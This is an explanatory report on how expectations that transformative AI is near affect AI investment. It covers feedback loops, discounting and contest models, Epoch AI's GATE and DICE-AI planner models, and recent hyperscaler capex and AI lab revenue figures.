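# How funding for AI responds to the belief that transformative AI is near

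## What is the claimed link between how near transformative AI seems and how much is spent on it?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not exist yet, but companies, investors and governments spend heavily on AI, in part because some of them expect transformative AI soon. Several researchers have argued that this expectation and the spending reinforce each other, because people who think transformative AI is near fund more AI development, which speeds up progress and makes a near arrival easier to believe in. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, and a "short" timeline puts that date only a few years away.

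AI timelines depend heavily on what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median was 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Two investors who both call AI "near" could therefore have in mind events whose median dates in the survey were 69 years apart.

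### The loop

The claimed link is a feedback loop. Belief that transformative AI is near raises spending on AI. That spending pays for researchers and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), which speed up progress. Visible progress then strengthens the belief.

Discussions of this spending often use three finance terms. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so a company that took in 1 billion dollars last month has a run rate of 12 billion, even if its revenue over the past twelve months was only 5 billion. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders demand before they fund a project. At any given cost of capital, a payoff is worth more today if it is expected sooner.

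*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, makes an early version of the claim. It lists economic incentives and first-mover incentives among the things that could speed AI up. Economic incentives grow as machines come closer to doing paid human work, and they don't depend on forecasts, since each improvement can pay for itself. First-mover incentives do depend on beliefs about timing. A government has little reason to race for AI if it thinks the technology is fifty years off, but a strong reason if it thinks a rival could have it in five. An essay from the Foundational Research Institute (2013) concluded that publicising the idea of an AI arms race might accelerate the race.

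Sociologists had already described the general pattern. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises about the future give many ventures in science and technology their momentum, especially before a product is on the market, when investment must continue even though nobody has shown that the technology is useful. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the semiconductor industry turned this observation into a shared roadmap, and Gordon Moore himself came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The comparison is limited because chipmakers could check their progress every year and each step was of a familiar kind, whereas transformative AI has no precedent and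 no agreed test.

The loop can also run in reverse. If progress disappoints, credit becomes more expensive, or share prices drop, as those of AI companies did in 2026, funders may cut back. Developers then buy less compute and hire fewer people, progress slows, and distant timelines start to look more reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the financial part of this reversal. The largest training runs already cost about 500 million dollars in compute, and projections for the next generation range from 1 to 10 billion. If these investments fail to bring in revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and training compute, which has been growing fivefold a year, would grow substantially more slowly. Further gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

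### Who pays, and what would make them stop

The money comes from five sources. Large companies, above all the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), pay out of their profits and would stop if those profits shrank or if shareholders demanded the cash. Venture investors, who buy stakes in young private companies, would stop if they no longer expected to sell those stakes at a higher price. Lenders would stop if they doubted that AI revenue would cover principal and interest. Governments would stop if the rivalry or security threat behind the spending eased, or if legislatures wanted the money for something else. Philanthropists would stop if their fortunes fell or if they thought another cause was more urgent.

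Short timelines matter more to some of the five than to others. An ordinary lender gets no share of the profits if AI turns out to be transformative, so a nearer date helps the lender only if it makes repayment more likely. A venture investor does get a share and may care about little else. A hyperscaler with a profitable advertising or cloud business can keep building through a year when outside investors have lost faith, but an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable models) that depends on outside money may not be able to. How strongly the loop runs, in either direction, therefore depends on who is paying at the time.

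Arguments about the loop often conflate three questions: whether the belief that transformative AI is near affects funding, whether funding affects progress, and whether the belief is correct. These questions can have different answers. A mistaken belief can still attract funding, and that funding can produce real progress that falls well short of what the funders expected.

### Does belief move money?

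AI spending is hard to interpret as evidence of how near firms think transformative AI is. Sarma and colleagues treat big technology firms' investment as an implicit forecast, but give reasons to discount it. A firm that doesn't believe transformative AI is imminent may spend anyway, because it would be catastrophic if a competitor got there first. The hyperscalers also have few comparably attractive ways to invest so much capital. In both cases, firms would believe in imminent transformative AI much less than the size of their spending suggests.

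*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports a finding by Giglio and colleagues (2021) that investors who said they expected higher returns did have more invested, but the difference was surprisingly small. People who manage their own savings are a poor stand-in for a cloud company's board or a venture fund, so the finding does not settle how those organizations behave. But it is another reason not to treat a change in stated timelines as a change in budgets.

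It is also not certain that belief always pushes spending up, since a government that expects transformative AI soon may fear it more. RAND has published a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work at human level or better). In the model, a state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived advantage of moving first against the perceived risks: an uncontrolled system, new weapons in the hands of non-experts, and a conflict between great powers. The model suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration, though its designers say it does not capture the full complexity of the current race. The result depends on how the state perceives both the advantage and the risks, so a short timeline that comes with a frightening accident could lead to regulation and less spending.

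### Does money move progress?

Economists can write this link down more exactly. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of the world economy, tracks effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Its stock $C$ changes according to

$$\dot{C} = C\,\frac{\dot{S}}{S} \;-\; \delta C \;+\; I H S$$

where a dot marks a rate of change, $S$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $H$ is the computing power that a unit of investment buys, $\delta$ is the rate at which hardware wears out, and $I$ is investment in new hardware. Better algorithms make the existing chips go further, wear shrinks the stock, and purchases add to it. Money comes in directly through $I$ and indirectly through the research that raises $H$ and $S$.

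The same equation shows why a reversal would slow progress without undoing it. If all spending stopped, the stock of working chips would decay at rate $\delta$, but $S$ would stay constant because algorithms are never lost in the model.

GATE also makes investment more expensive when it happens faster. Adding an amount $x$ to a capital stock $K$ costs $x + a x^2 / 2K$, where $a$ is a constant, with a similar rule for compute. If $a$ is set at one year for illustration, growing the stock by 10 percent in a year costs 10.5 percent of its value, while doubling it in a year costs 150 percent. Spending rushed by a sudden conviction that transformative AI is close would therefore buy less per dollar than the same sum spread over a longer period.

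*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a more direct claim about progress. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given rate of success. The paper starts from steady growth in both the time horizon and the compute spent on research and development, and derives that the growth rate of the time horizon is causally proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving compute growth would therefore halve time horizon growth. The data, which cover OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, fit this claim, but the causal part rests on the theory, because the data would also fit if a third factor, such as a growing stock of talented researchers, drove both trends.

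In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop that does not depend on forecasts. Better AI raises output, output pays for more compute and data, and these make AI better. "Output" can mean that of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company, and they consider it self-evident that the loop is already running at the company level. They measure the loop's strength by multiplying elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. For example, if a 1 percent gain in capability raises revenue by 2 percent, and 1 percent more training compute raises capability by 0.3 percent, the product is 0.6. The loop alone produces growth that gradually slows if the product is below 1, and growth that speeds up if it is above 1.

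That calculation assumes that investment in compute rises one-for-one with output, and belief would affect spending through this assumption. Venture investors and lenders let an AI lab spend income it has not yet earned. While they expect transformative AI soon, the lab's spending can far exceed its revenue. If they stop expecting it, the lab can spend only what its customers pay, minus what it owes. Spending therefore depends on two feedback loops, one driven by sales and the other by expectations, and only the second can collapse within a week.

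Both differ from the loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop would sustain an acceleration by itself if each one-unit gain on a standard index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual increase since coding agents arrived at about 9 percent, and they think it has been rising. If this back-of-the-envelope estimate is roughly right, AI research still needs growing amounts of compute and labour, and the money to pay for them, to keep up its pace.

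### Is the belief right?

Progress in AI appears to shift beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and that prediction markets often jump to shorter timelines after a major model release. It is harder to tell whether forecasters are learning something or just reacting to excitement, because no AGI forecasts have resolved that could be used to score them, and some participants in these markets have a financial stake in AI companies.

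GATE has an optional component that models orderly learning by a decision-maker who represents society as a whole. The decision-maker starts with several hypotheses about how much work AI can automate as compute grows, and drops each one that the facts contradict. For example, three equally likely hypotheses might be that automation stalls at 20 percent of tasks, stalls at 50 percent, or reaches 100 percent. All three predict the same thing up to 20 percent, so observation can't distinguish between them until then. Once AI passes 20 percent, the probability of full automation rises from one third to one half, and past 50 percent it becomes a certainty. In the meantime, uncertainty lowers or delays investment. But Epoch AI built the component so that the true path always ends in full automation, which means that confidence in that outcome can only rise. The model therefore cannot represent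 the case that matters most to a sceptic, in which AI stalls at 50 percent after investors have paid for full automation.

The history of other technologies is a reason to take that case seriously. The Expectations Network, a research group founded in 2002 to study such promises, observes that new fields such as nanotechnology often rely on visionary claims, and that the early hype often far exceeds the results. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hype drives investment even though a breakthrough often doesn't follow.

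The spending is also hard to use as evidence that the belief is right, because the firms that invest most are often the ones that announce the shortest timelines. Sarma and colleagues warn that these firms' forecasts and budgets reinforce each other and so cannot serve as independent confirmation. Yet in the same review they also rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, on a scale meant to reflect consistency and independence. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, and the warning is better supported. Someone who shortens a timeline because Microsoft is building data centres counts the same opinion twice, since Microsoft is building them partly because of short timelines.

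A forecast can come true because people act on it, as Moore's Law did for decades. A forecast of transformative AI can come true this way only if a lack of money is what limits progress. If progress depends instead on an idea nobody has had yet, funders could spend for years in the belief that transformative AI is near without bringing it much closer.

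## How does the prospect of returns turn into spending?

The most an investor should pay today for a chance at a future prize depends on how likely the prize is, how much of it the investor would get, how large it is and how long it takes to arrive:

$$V = p \times s \times W \times e^{-rT}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the bet today, $p$ the probability of success, $s$ the share of the prize that the investor captures, $W$ the size of the prize, $r$ the cost of capital and $T$ the number of years to wait. The last factor discounts the payoff, which means it reduces the payoff's value today, and reduces it more the later the payoff comes.

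Suppose transformative AI would be worth $10 trillion, and an investor sees a 10 percent chance of success and expects to capture 20 percent of the value. If the payoff were immediate, the bet would be worth $200 billion. Waiting reduces that value as follows.

| Cost of capital | Value if the wait is 20 years | Value if the wait is 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 27 billion dollars | 121 billion dollars |
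| 15 percent | 10 billion dollars | 94 billion dollars |
| Loss when the rate rises | 63 percent | 22 percent |

At a 10 percent cost of capital, shortening the wait from twenty years to five makes the bet four and a half times as valuable. Raising the chance of success from 10 to 45 percent would have the same effect. The shorter wait also makes the bet less sensitive to interest rates, because a five-point rise in the cost of capital reduces its value by a fraction $1 - e^{-0.05T}$, which grows with the wait of $T$ years. So a belief that transformative AI is near both raises spending and makes that spending less likely to be cut when the cost of capital rises.

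The protection is weaker if the prize is a stream of profits, because a higher cost of capital also lowers the stream's value on the day it starts. A company that earned 1 trillion dollars a year forever would be worth 10 trillion at a 10 percent cost of capital but only 6.7 trillion at 15 percent. With that effect included, the near bet loses 48 percent of its value and the distant one 75 percent. Profits this large are imaginable because the work AI might take over is so valuable. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's total pay for labour at about 50 trillion dollars a year, so 1 trillion would be 2 percent of it.

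Investors don't know $T$, and the uncertainty makes the bet more valuable. Suppose one investor is sure the wait will be 20 years, while another gives equal odds to 5 years and 35, which also averages 20. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the bet is worth 27 billion dollars to the first investor and 64 billion to the second, and 95 percent of that 64 billion comes from the chance that the wait is short. An investor can therefore expect a fairly long wait on average and still spend mostly because it might be short.

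The formula gives a ceiling on spending, but spending makes sense only to the extent that it changes $p$, $s$ or $T$. An investor who would get the same share of the prize on the same date regardless has no reason to spend anything. Bringing the date forward by a year is worth about 13 billion dollars to the investor with a five-year wait and just under 3 billion to the one with a twenty-year wait. Raising $s$ can be worth far more, and a company usually raises its share at a competitor's expense.

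### Spending against rivals

The standard model of such a fight, which goes back to Gordon Tullock in 1980, treats it as a lottery in which firms buy tickets. If $B$ is the discounted value of the whole prize, including the chance that it never arrives, and firm $i$ spends $x_i$, its expected profit is

$$\frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N}\,B \;-\; x_i$$

Each of the $N$ firms raises its spending until an extra dollar returns exactly one dollar. If the firms are identical and the prize is worth $B$, each spends $B(N-1)/N^2$, for a total of $B(N-1)/N$. Two firms together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two thirds, and five spend 80 percent.

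The 20 percent share in the worked example fits a race between five equal firms. With a five-year wait and a 10 percent cost of capital, the whole prize is worth 607 billion dollars today. Each firm spends 97 billion to hold a stake worth 121 billion, so the five together spend 485 billion. With a twenty-year wait, their combined spending falls to 108 billion. A single owner would spend almost nothing in this model, because spending affects only who gets the prize, not whether it arrives. A real monopolist would have to fund the research that creates the prize, but would not have to spend more to compete with rivals.

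A firm's best choice also depends on how much its rivals spend. If the prize is worth $B$ and the rivals together spend $R$, the firm does best to spend $\sqrt{BR} - R$. For a prize worth 100 billion dollars, it should spend 16 billion if its rivals spend 4 billion, and 25 billion if they spend 25 billion. But if they spend 64 billion, it should spend only 16 billion, because they are too far ahead to be worth matching. A firm may therefore raise or cut its spending when it learns that a competitor has raised its budget.

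Several things keep firms from spending the whole prize. Costs may rise faster than effort, for instance because the last chips and power connections are the most expensive. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that if cost grows with effort to the power $\gamma$, $N$ firms together spend a share $\frac{1}{\gamma}\frac{N-1}{N}$ of the prize. Three firms whose costs rise with the square of their effort therefore spend one third of it, compared with two thirds if costs rose in proportion to effort. The lottery also happens only once, whereas AI companies compete through successive model releases. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals in a series of battles never spend the full prize if a finite number of battles can decide the winner.

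Rivalry can also lead firms to develop a technology further than one firm would alone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms improving a technology, where each step increases the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm gains from another step if the step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. The model assumes that this percentage gain is at least as large when the rival is more advanced. The last firm still developing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would, so development never stops earlier under competition than under a monopoly. Some heads of AI labs describe a similar situation. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. Amodei added that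 such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition between labs from that of simple impatience. In his model, three labs each divide their compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. A lab that does more capability research gets its payoff sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

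Impatience accounts for little of this difference. At racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, roughly the expected number of catastrophes, by 0.083. Labs that only wanted their money sooner and ignored the danger to their rivals would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, so competition for the prize must explain why the racing labs refuse it. But Gan set the strength of that competition so that racing labs would devote half their compute to capability research, and its large role partly reflects the share he assumed. His labs also decide how to use the compute they have, while investors decide how much compute labs get.

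In all these contest models, the prize stays the same size however many firms pursue it. In an ordinary market, competitors cut prices, so part of the prize goes to customers. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers that first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition can lower each developer's return on extra capability, and when it does, a dominant developer has the stronger incentive to expand its compute. Whether rivalry raises spending on AI thus depends on whether the leader can keep its lead long enough to profit from it. If competitors can copy a new model within months, a developer gains less from being first and has less reason to outspend them.

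Firms also spend on AI to keep up with rivals, so their budgets are as poor a guide to expected productivity as to timelines. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment*, the economist Jessica Wachter uses firms' AI investment to roughly estimate the productivity gain it implies, though she allows that firms may be mistaken. But if a search company spends billions to stop a competitor's chatbot from taking its advertising, the spending may make sense for the company even if AI adds little to economic output.

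### The value of waiting

Even an investor who expects a profit may do better to wait. Money spent on a data centre is hard to recover, and by waiting another year the investor may learn whether customers want what it produces. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, summarises the standard result that an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff generally needs more than a positive expected profit to be justified.

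Suppose a data centre costs 10 billion dollars and will be worth 18 billion if demand for AI is strong and 4 billion if it is weak, with equal odds. Building now yields an expected profit of 1 billion. A company that waits a year to learn whether demand is strong will build only if it is. It then has a 50 percent chance of making 8 billion, which is worth about 3.6 billion today after discounting at 10 percent. If the same computing power costs 20 percent less by then, the expected profit from waiting rises to about 4.5 billion in today's terms.

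The example leaves out the income that the data centre would have earned during that year, which is large at recent prices. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values an idle hour of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at 2.40 dollars, the price at which its owner could rent it out. That is about 21,000 dollars a year, or 70 percent of the chip's price, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 30,000 dollars. Electricity and other running costs would take part of that income. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates, with a considerable margin of error, that a modern AI data centre pays for itself in about one year at on-demand rental prices. If so, a company that builds now can recover its money before next year's cheaper chips arrive, and then buy those as well.

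That argument for building now depends on rental prices, and much of the demand behind those prices comes from the boom itself. If prices halved, the payback period would at least double, and the next generation of chips would arrive before the owner had recovered the cost of the last one. Many companies would then find waiting to build attractive at about the same time, since they face similar prices.

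Uncertainty also weakens the link between belief and spending. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a 2007 study by Bloom and colleagues, who found that uncertainty can make investment less responsive when changes are costly or hard to reverse. An encouraging forecast may therefore raise spending less when firms are unsure whether to trust it. Firms can also take a middle course, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* calls piloting, by paying a limited amount to learn and deciding on the full commitment later. Venture investors do something similar when they fund a company in rounds.

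Rivalry reduces the value of waiting. An option to invest later is valuable only if the investor can count on being able to use it, and an AI lab that pauses while others build may find that the customers, researchers and power connections it needs are no longer available. Whether a lab should wait therefore depends on how much of the returns go to the first lab to succeed. That share also determines whether rivalry raises spending.

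### How GATE chooses investment

Epoch AI's GATE model combines discounting, uncertainty and the cost of haste in one calculation, but does not include rivalry. Its three modules form a loop.

The AI development module turns money into effective compute, which the economy then divides between training new systems and running existing ones. The two uses can partly replace each other. Epoch AI estimates that, within limits, running a system with 10 to 100 times as much compute improves its abilities about as much as training it with 10 times as much.

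The automation module turns compute into work. Larger training runs automate no additional tasks until they reach a certain threshold. Beyond that, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same share of tasks until AI can do them all. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as the threshold, and AI can do no tasks at the threshold, each tenfold increase adds a quarter of all tasks. The compute not used for training is used to run "digital workers", which do the tasks that AI can already do.

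The macroeconomic module turns the work of humans and digital workers into output. Total labour input is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \ell_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the amount of human and digital labour on task $i$. The parameter $\rho$ is negative, which means that the tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of labour on one task holds back the whole economy. At GATE's default value of $-0.65$, an unlimited supply of digital workers for 30 percent of tasks could raise total labour input only about two and a half times, even if every displaced worker moved to the remaining 70 percent. At full automation this limit disappears. Much of the payoff therefore lies at the end of the process, and a planner has a strong reason to hurry towards it.

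Part of the output goes back into AI, and a single imaginary planner decides how much. The planner controls the whole world economy, wants people to be as well off as possible and chooses the investment path that maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\theta t}\,u(c_t)\,dt$$

where $c_t$ is consumption per person at time $t$, $u(c_t)$ the benefit that people get from it, and $\theta$ the rate at which the planner discounts the future, adjusted for growth in the labour force. The richer people are, the less an extra dollar of consumption adds to $u$. The exponential plays the same part as $e^{-rT}$ in the investor's formula. Each dollar that goes into chips or research is a dollar that nobody consumes today, and the planner keeps investing in AI for as long as the later consumption is worth more.

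Adjustment costs discourage the planner from making all its investments at once. GATE makes rapid expansion more expensive for compute than for ordinary capital, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. With a cost exponent of 3 and a time constant of one year, both chosen for illustration, doubling the world's compute in a year would cost 2.3 times the value of the existing stock, compared with 1.5 times for ordinary capital.

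Chips also lose about 30 percent of their value a year through wear and obsolescence. After five years, a stock of chips keeps 22 percent of its value, and after twenty years less than 1 percent. A planner who expects full automation in twenty years gains almost nothing by buying chips today to use then, though better algorithms and trained models would last. How soon automation is expected therefore matters even more for hardware spending than discounting alone implies.

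With the optional uncertainty setting on, the planner learns only gradually how far automation can go. Because it dislikes risk, it then invests less or later. Another option accounts for research benefits that investors cannot capture, such as those from an algorithm that competitors copy. It divides the effect the planner expects from research spending by a number called the R&D wedge. With a wedge of 10, the planner invests as if only a tenth of each research dollar did any good, and it never corrects this estimate, even when research does better than planned.

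### How much GATE recommends

When Epoch AI launched GATE in March 2025, it reported that investment in compute could exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. The default settings put 20 percent of world output into AI immediately, which Epoch AI called unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put the best level of investment for 2025 at 25 trillion dollars, or 24 percent of world output. They compared this with the 500 billion dollars that OpenAI and its partners had promised for the Stargate data-centre project.

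Uncertainty lowers the figure, but not by enough to close the gap. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner even odds that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks or reach all of them, and combined this with an R&D wedge of 10. Initial investment fell to about 15 percent of world output. Nearly all of the drop came from the uncertainty, since the wedge alone barely changed investment. In the simple formula, halving the probability of success would halve the value of the bet. In GATE, investment falls by 38 percent, perhaps because partial automation still yields some return.

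How much of AI's value investors can capture may still matter despite the wedge's weak effect, because the wedge applies only to research on hardware and software. When the planner buys chips, it still counts every benefit to everyone, including lower prices for customers and profits for other companies. In the investor's formula, this means the planner's share $s$ is always 100 percent, and with the uncertainty option off, success is also certain. An investor with a 10 percent chance of success and a 20 percent share would count one fiftieth of the same payoff. One fiftieth of 25 trillion dollars is 500 billion. The comparison is crude, because the best level of spending doesn't rise in proportion to the payoff, but it suggests that ordinary doubts about success and market share could explain much of the gap.

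Potlogea and Ho say they cannot identify the main cause. They mention possible regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work and investors' dislike of the unfamiliar, and they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harms of faster development. That evidence is weak, because the case for investment comes from the same assumptions about automation as GATE's growth forecast. With its default settings, GATE predicted that the world economy would grow by 23 percent in 2027, which its designers consider extremely unlikely.

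GATE's most important limitation is that it models a benevolent planner rather than a market. The planner has no shareholders or lenders, and the model has no prices or interest rates, so it cannot show what happens to AI spending when credit becomes more expensive. It also has no competing firms, and the economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, pointed out that this omission can bias the result in either direction. Firms may invest too little because they can't capture all the benefits of research, but they may also invest too much where the winner takes most of the market, to improve their chances of monopoly profits. Firms also don't pay for the dangers that AI imposes on everyone else. A benevolent planner should count those dangers, but GATE leaves them out.

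GATE also treats compute and algorithms as the only obstacles to better AI, so a shortage of training data cannot slow progress in the model. It assumes that digital workers can do physical work without robots. Epoch AI warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best path, and that the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts. The model is more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers investment than for estimating how much the world should spend.

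### A slower path in DICE-AI

A planner chooses a different path in DICE-AI, the model introduced in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026). DICE-AI adds an AI sector to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and has two scenarios. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. Only the second would count as transformative AI.

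Without climate damage in the model, the best share of output to invest in AI first falls and then rises, because AI helps growth in two ways. It speeds up innovation, but new ideas become harder to find as the economy advances, so this benefit favours early investment. It also automates tasks, which raises the share of income going to owners of capital. That effect builds up over decades and favours later investment.

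In GATE, faster spending brings forward the date of full automation. In DICE-AI, automation approaches its limit gradually, with no threshold worth rushing to reach. A belief that transformative AI is near can trigger a surge of investment only if investors think there is such a threshold. Investors who expect AI to improve the economy steadily have less reason to concentrate their spending in a few years.

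In the DICE-AI model, lower future returns also reduce investment in AI. In the information-technology scenario with weak climate policy, the planner invests 1.96 percent of output in AI in 2050 and 3.25 percent in 2100, compared with 2.08 and 3.72 percent without climate damage. The effect is much larger if AI resembles an industrial revolution. The share in 2100 is then 5.1 percent under weak climate policy but 12.7 percent if policy holds warming below 2°C, because AI is more profitable in a less damaged economy.

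In DICE-AI, the recommended investment follows a different path but is also very large at the start. The paper reports spending on cutting emissions in 2025 and the ratio of that spending to AI investment. Together these imply AI investment of roughly 4 trillion dollars in the information-technology scenario and 20 trillion in the industrial-revolution scenario, though both estimates are imprecise because the reported figures are heavily rounded. The larger estimate is close to GATE's, but this is only weak confirmation because both models assume a planner who collects all the benefits of AI and faces no rivals or lenders.

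## How fast has money come into AI, and did forecasters foresee it?

In 2012 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) together spent about 11 billion dollars on capital expenditure, according to their annual reports. For 2026 they plan to spend 720 to 740 billion. The table shows the figures for the years between in billions of dollars, with a dash where a figure is missing.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Capex as a share of US GDP | Investment in all AI companies | OpenAI's main funding round | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
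|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11 | 0.07% | – | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 24 | 0.1% | 25 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 97 | 0.5% | 222 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 131 | 0.6% | 361 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 159 | 0.6% | 253 | – | 0.03 | – |
| 2023 | 155 | 0.6% | 201 | 10 | – | 0.04 |
| 2024 | 251 | 0.9% | 253 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 2025 | 416 | 1.4% | 582 | 40 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| 2026 | 720–740 (planned) | 2.3% | – | 122 | over 40 (run rate in August) | 33.2 (nine months) |

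The capex figures up to 2025 come from company accounts, and auditors check the annual ones. The total for 2015 was compiled by Voronoi, those for 2020 to 2022 by Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and those for 2023 to 2025 by Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and its 2024 edition. The compilers' figures differ by a few percent, partly because companies define capex differently. Epoch AI explains that Microsoft counts equipment it acquires through long leases, while Alphabet reports only cash payments. The gap is much larger for Google's 2025 capex, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts above 150 billion dollars and Platformonomics puts at 91.5 billion. The lower figure must be right, since Google spent only about 24 billion in the third quarter, a pace of less than 100 billion a year.

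The 2026 figure is company guidance that Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX* from earnings reports at the end of October. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by September, so to meet that guidance they need another quarter about as large as the third, which was a record. No company discloses how much of its capex goes to AI, and Amazon's total includes warehouses and trucks. The GDP shares for 2023 and 2025 come from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as Asianet Newsable reported. The other shares are capex divided by GDP. They show the scale of the spending, some of which takes place outside the United States.

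Anthropic's revenue figures come from the prospectus for its share sale, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but figures for part of a year can be unaudited. A News reported the nine-month total for 2026. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from leaks published by the blogger Ed Zitron and the *Financial Times*, according to *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment on them and, according to Quartz (2026), has never released audited accounts to the public. The figures for its funding rounds come from company announcements, except for the $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023, which the press reported.

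A run rate annualizes recent revenue, so when revenue grows this quickly, it can far exceed revenue for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about 9 billion dollars, roughly twice its revenue for that year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that for sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic books the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI books only its own share. Adding their run rates together therefore mixes two measures, but the growth is too large for this accounting difference to explain. The combined run rate rose from 2.1 billion dollars at the start of 2024 to 6.5 billion a year later, 30 billion at the start of 2026 and 105 billion by August.

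Hyperscaler capex grew by about 28 percent a year from 2012 to 2023, mostly to serve cloud customers, search and social media. If the companies meet their 2026 plans, growth from 2023 to 2026 will average about 68 percent a year. Stanford HAI's measure of investment in AI companies, which includes takeovers and public share sales, fell by 44 percent between 2021 and 2023, then almost tripled in the next two years. The number of very large deals grew fastest, from 15 private funding rounds above 1 billion dollars in 2024 to 28 in 2025. Anthropic's round of September 2025 raised 13 billion dollars.

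### What drew the money

AI budgets may be rising because customers are already paying for more computing than the companies can supply, because companies fear that a rival will beat them, or because those who control the money believe that transformative AI is near. Any of the three would raise budgets, so the useful evidence for telling them apart is who spent, when, and what they said at the time.

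OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and executives changed their language within weeks. Google declared an internal "code red", and in February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented a new version of Bing as the start of a race. Budgets took much longer to change. Microsoft raised its capital spending by 45 percent in 2023, but Meta and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, cut theirs, AWS for the first time. At Google, according to Platformonomics, more than a year passed before construction sped up noticeably. Together, the four companies' capital spending was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2022.

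Microsoft's head start fits the demand explanation, because it hosted ChatGPT and saw the new traffic before anyone else. Google's delay is harder to interpret, because data centres take years to plan and supply with power. Its 2023 budget could have been similar whether or not its leaders were alarmed.

Since then, executives have mostly justified capex by pointing to orders. Microsoft told investors in early 2025 that it had to build for contracts customers had already signed. The analyst Gil Luria described the construction in Fortune (2026) as unprecedented but in step with demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capex was not buying enough compute to serve every customer. Andy Jassy of Amazon, the largest spender, told investors in October 2026 that AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. He called this a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity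 and conceded that spreading the cost over 25 years would have been more convenient.

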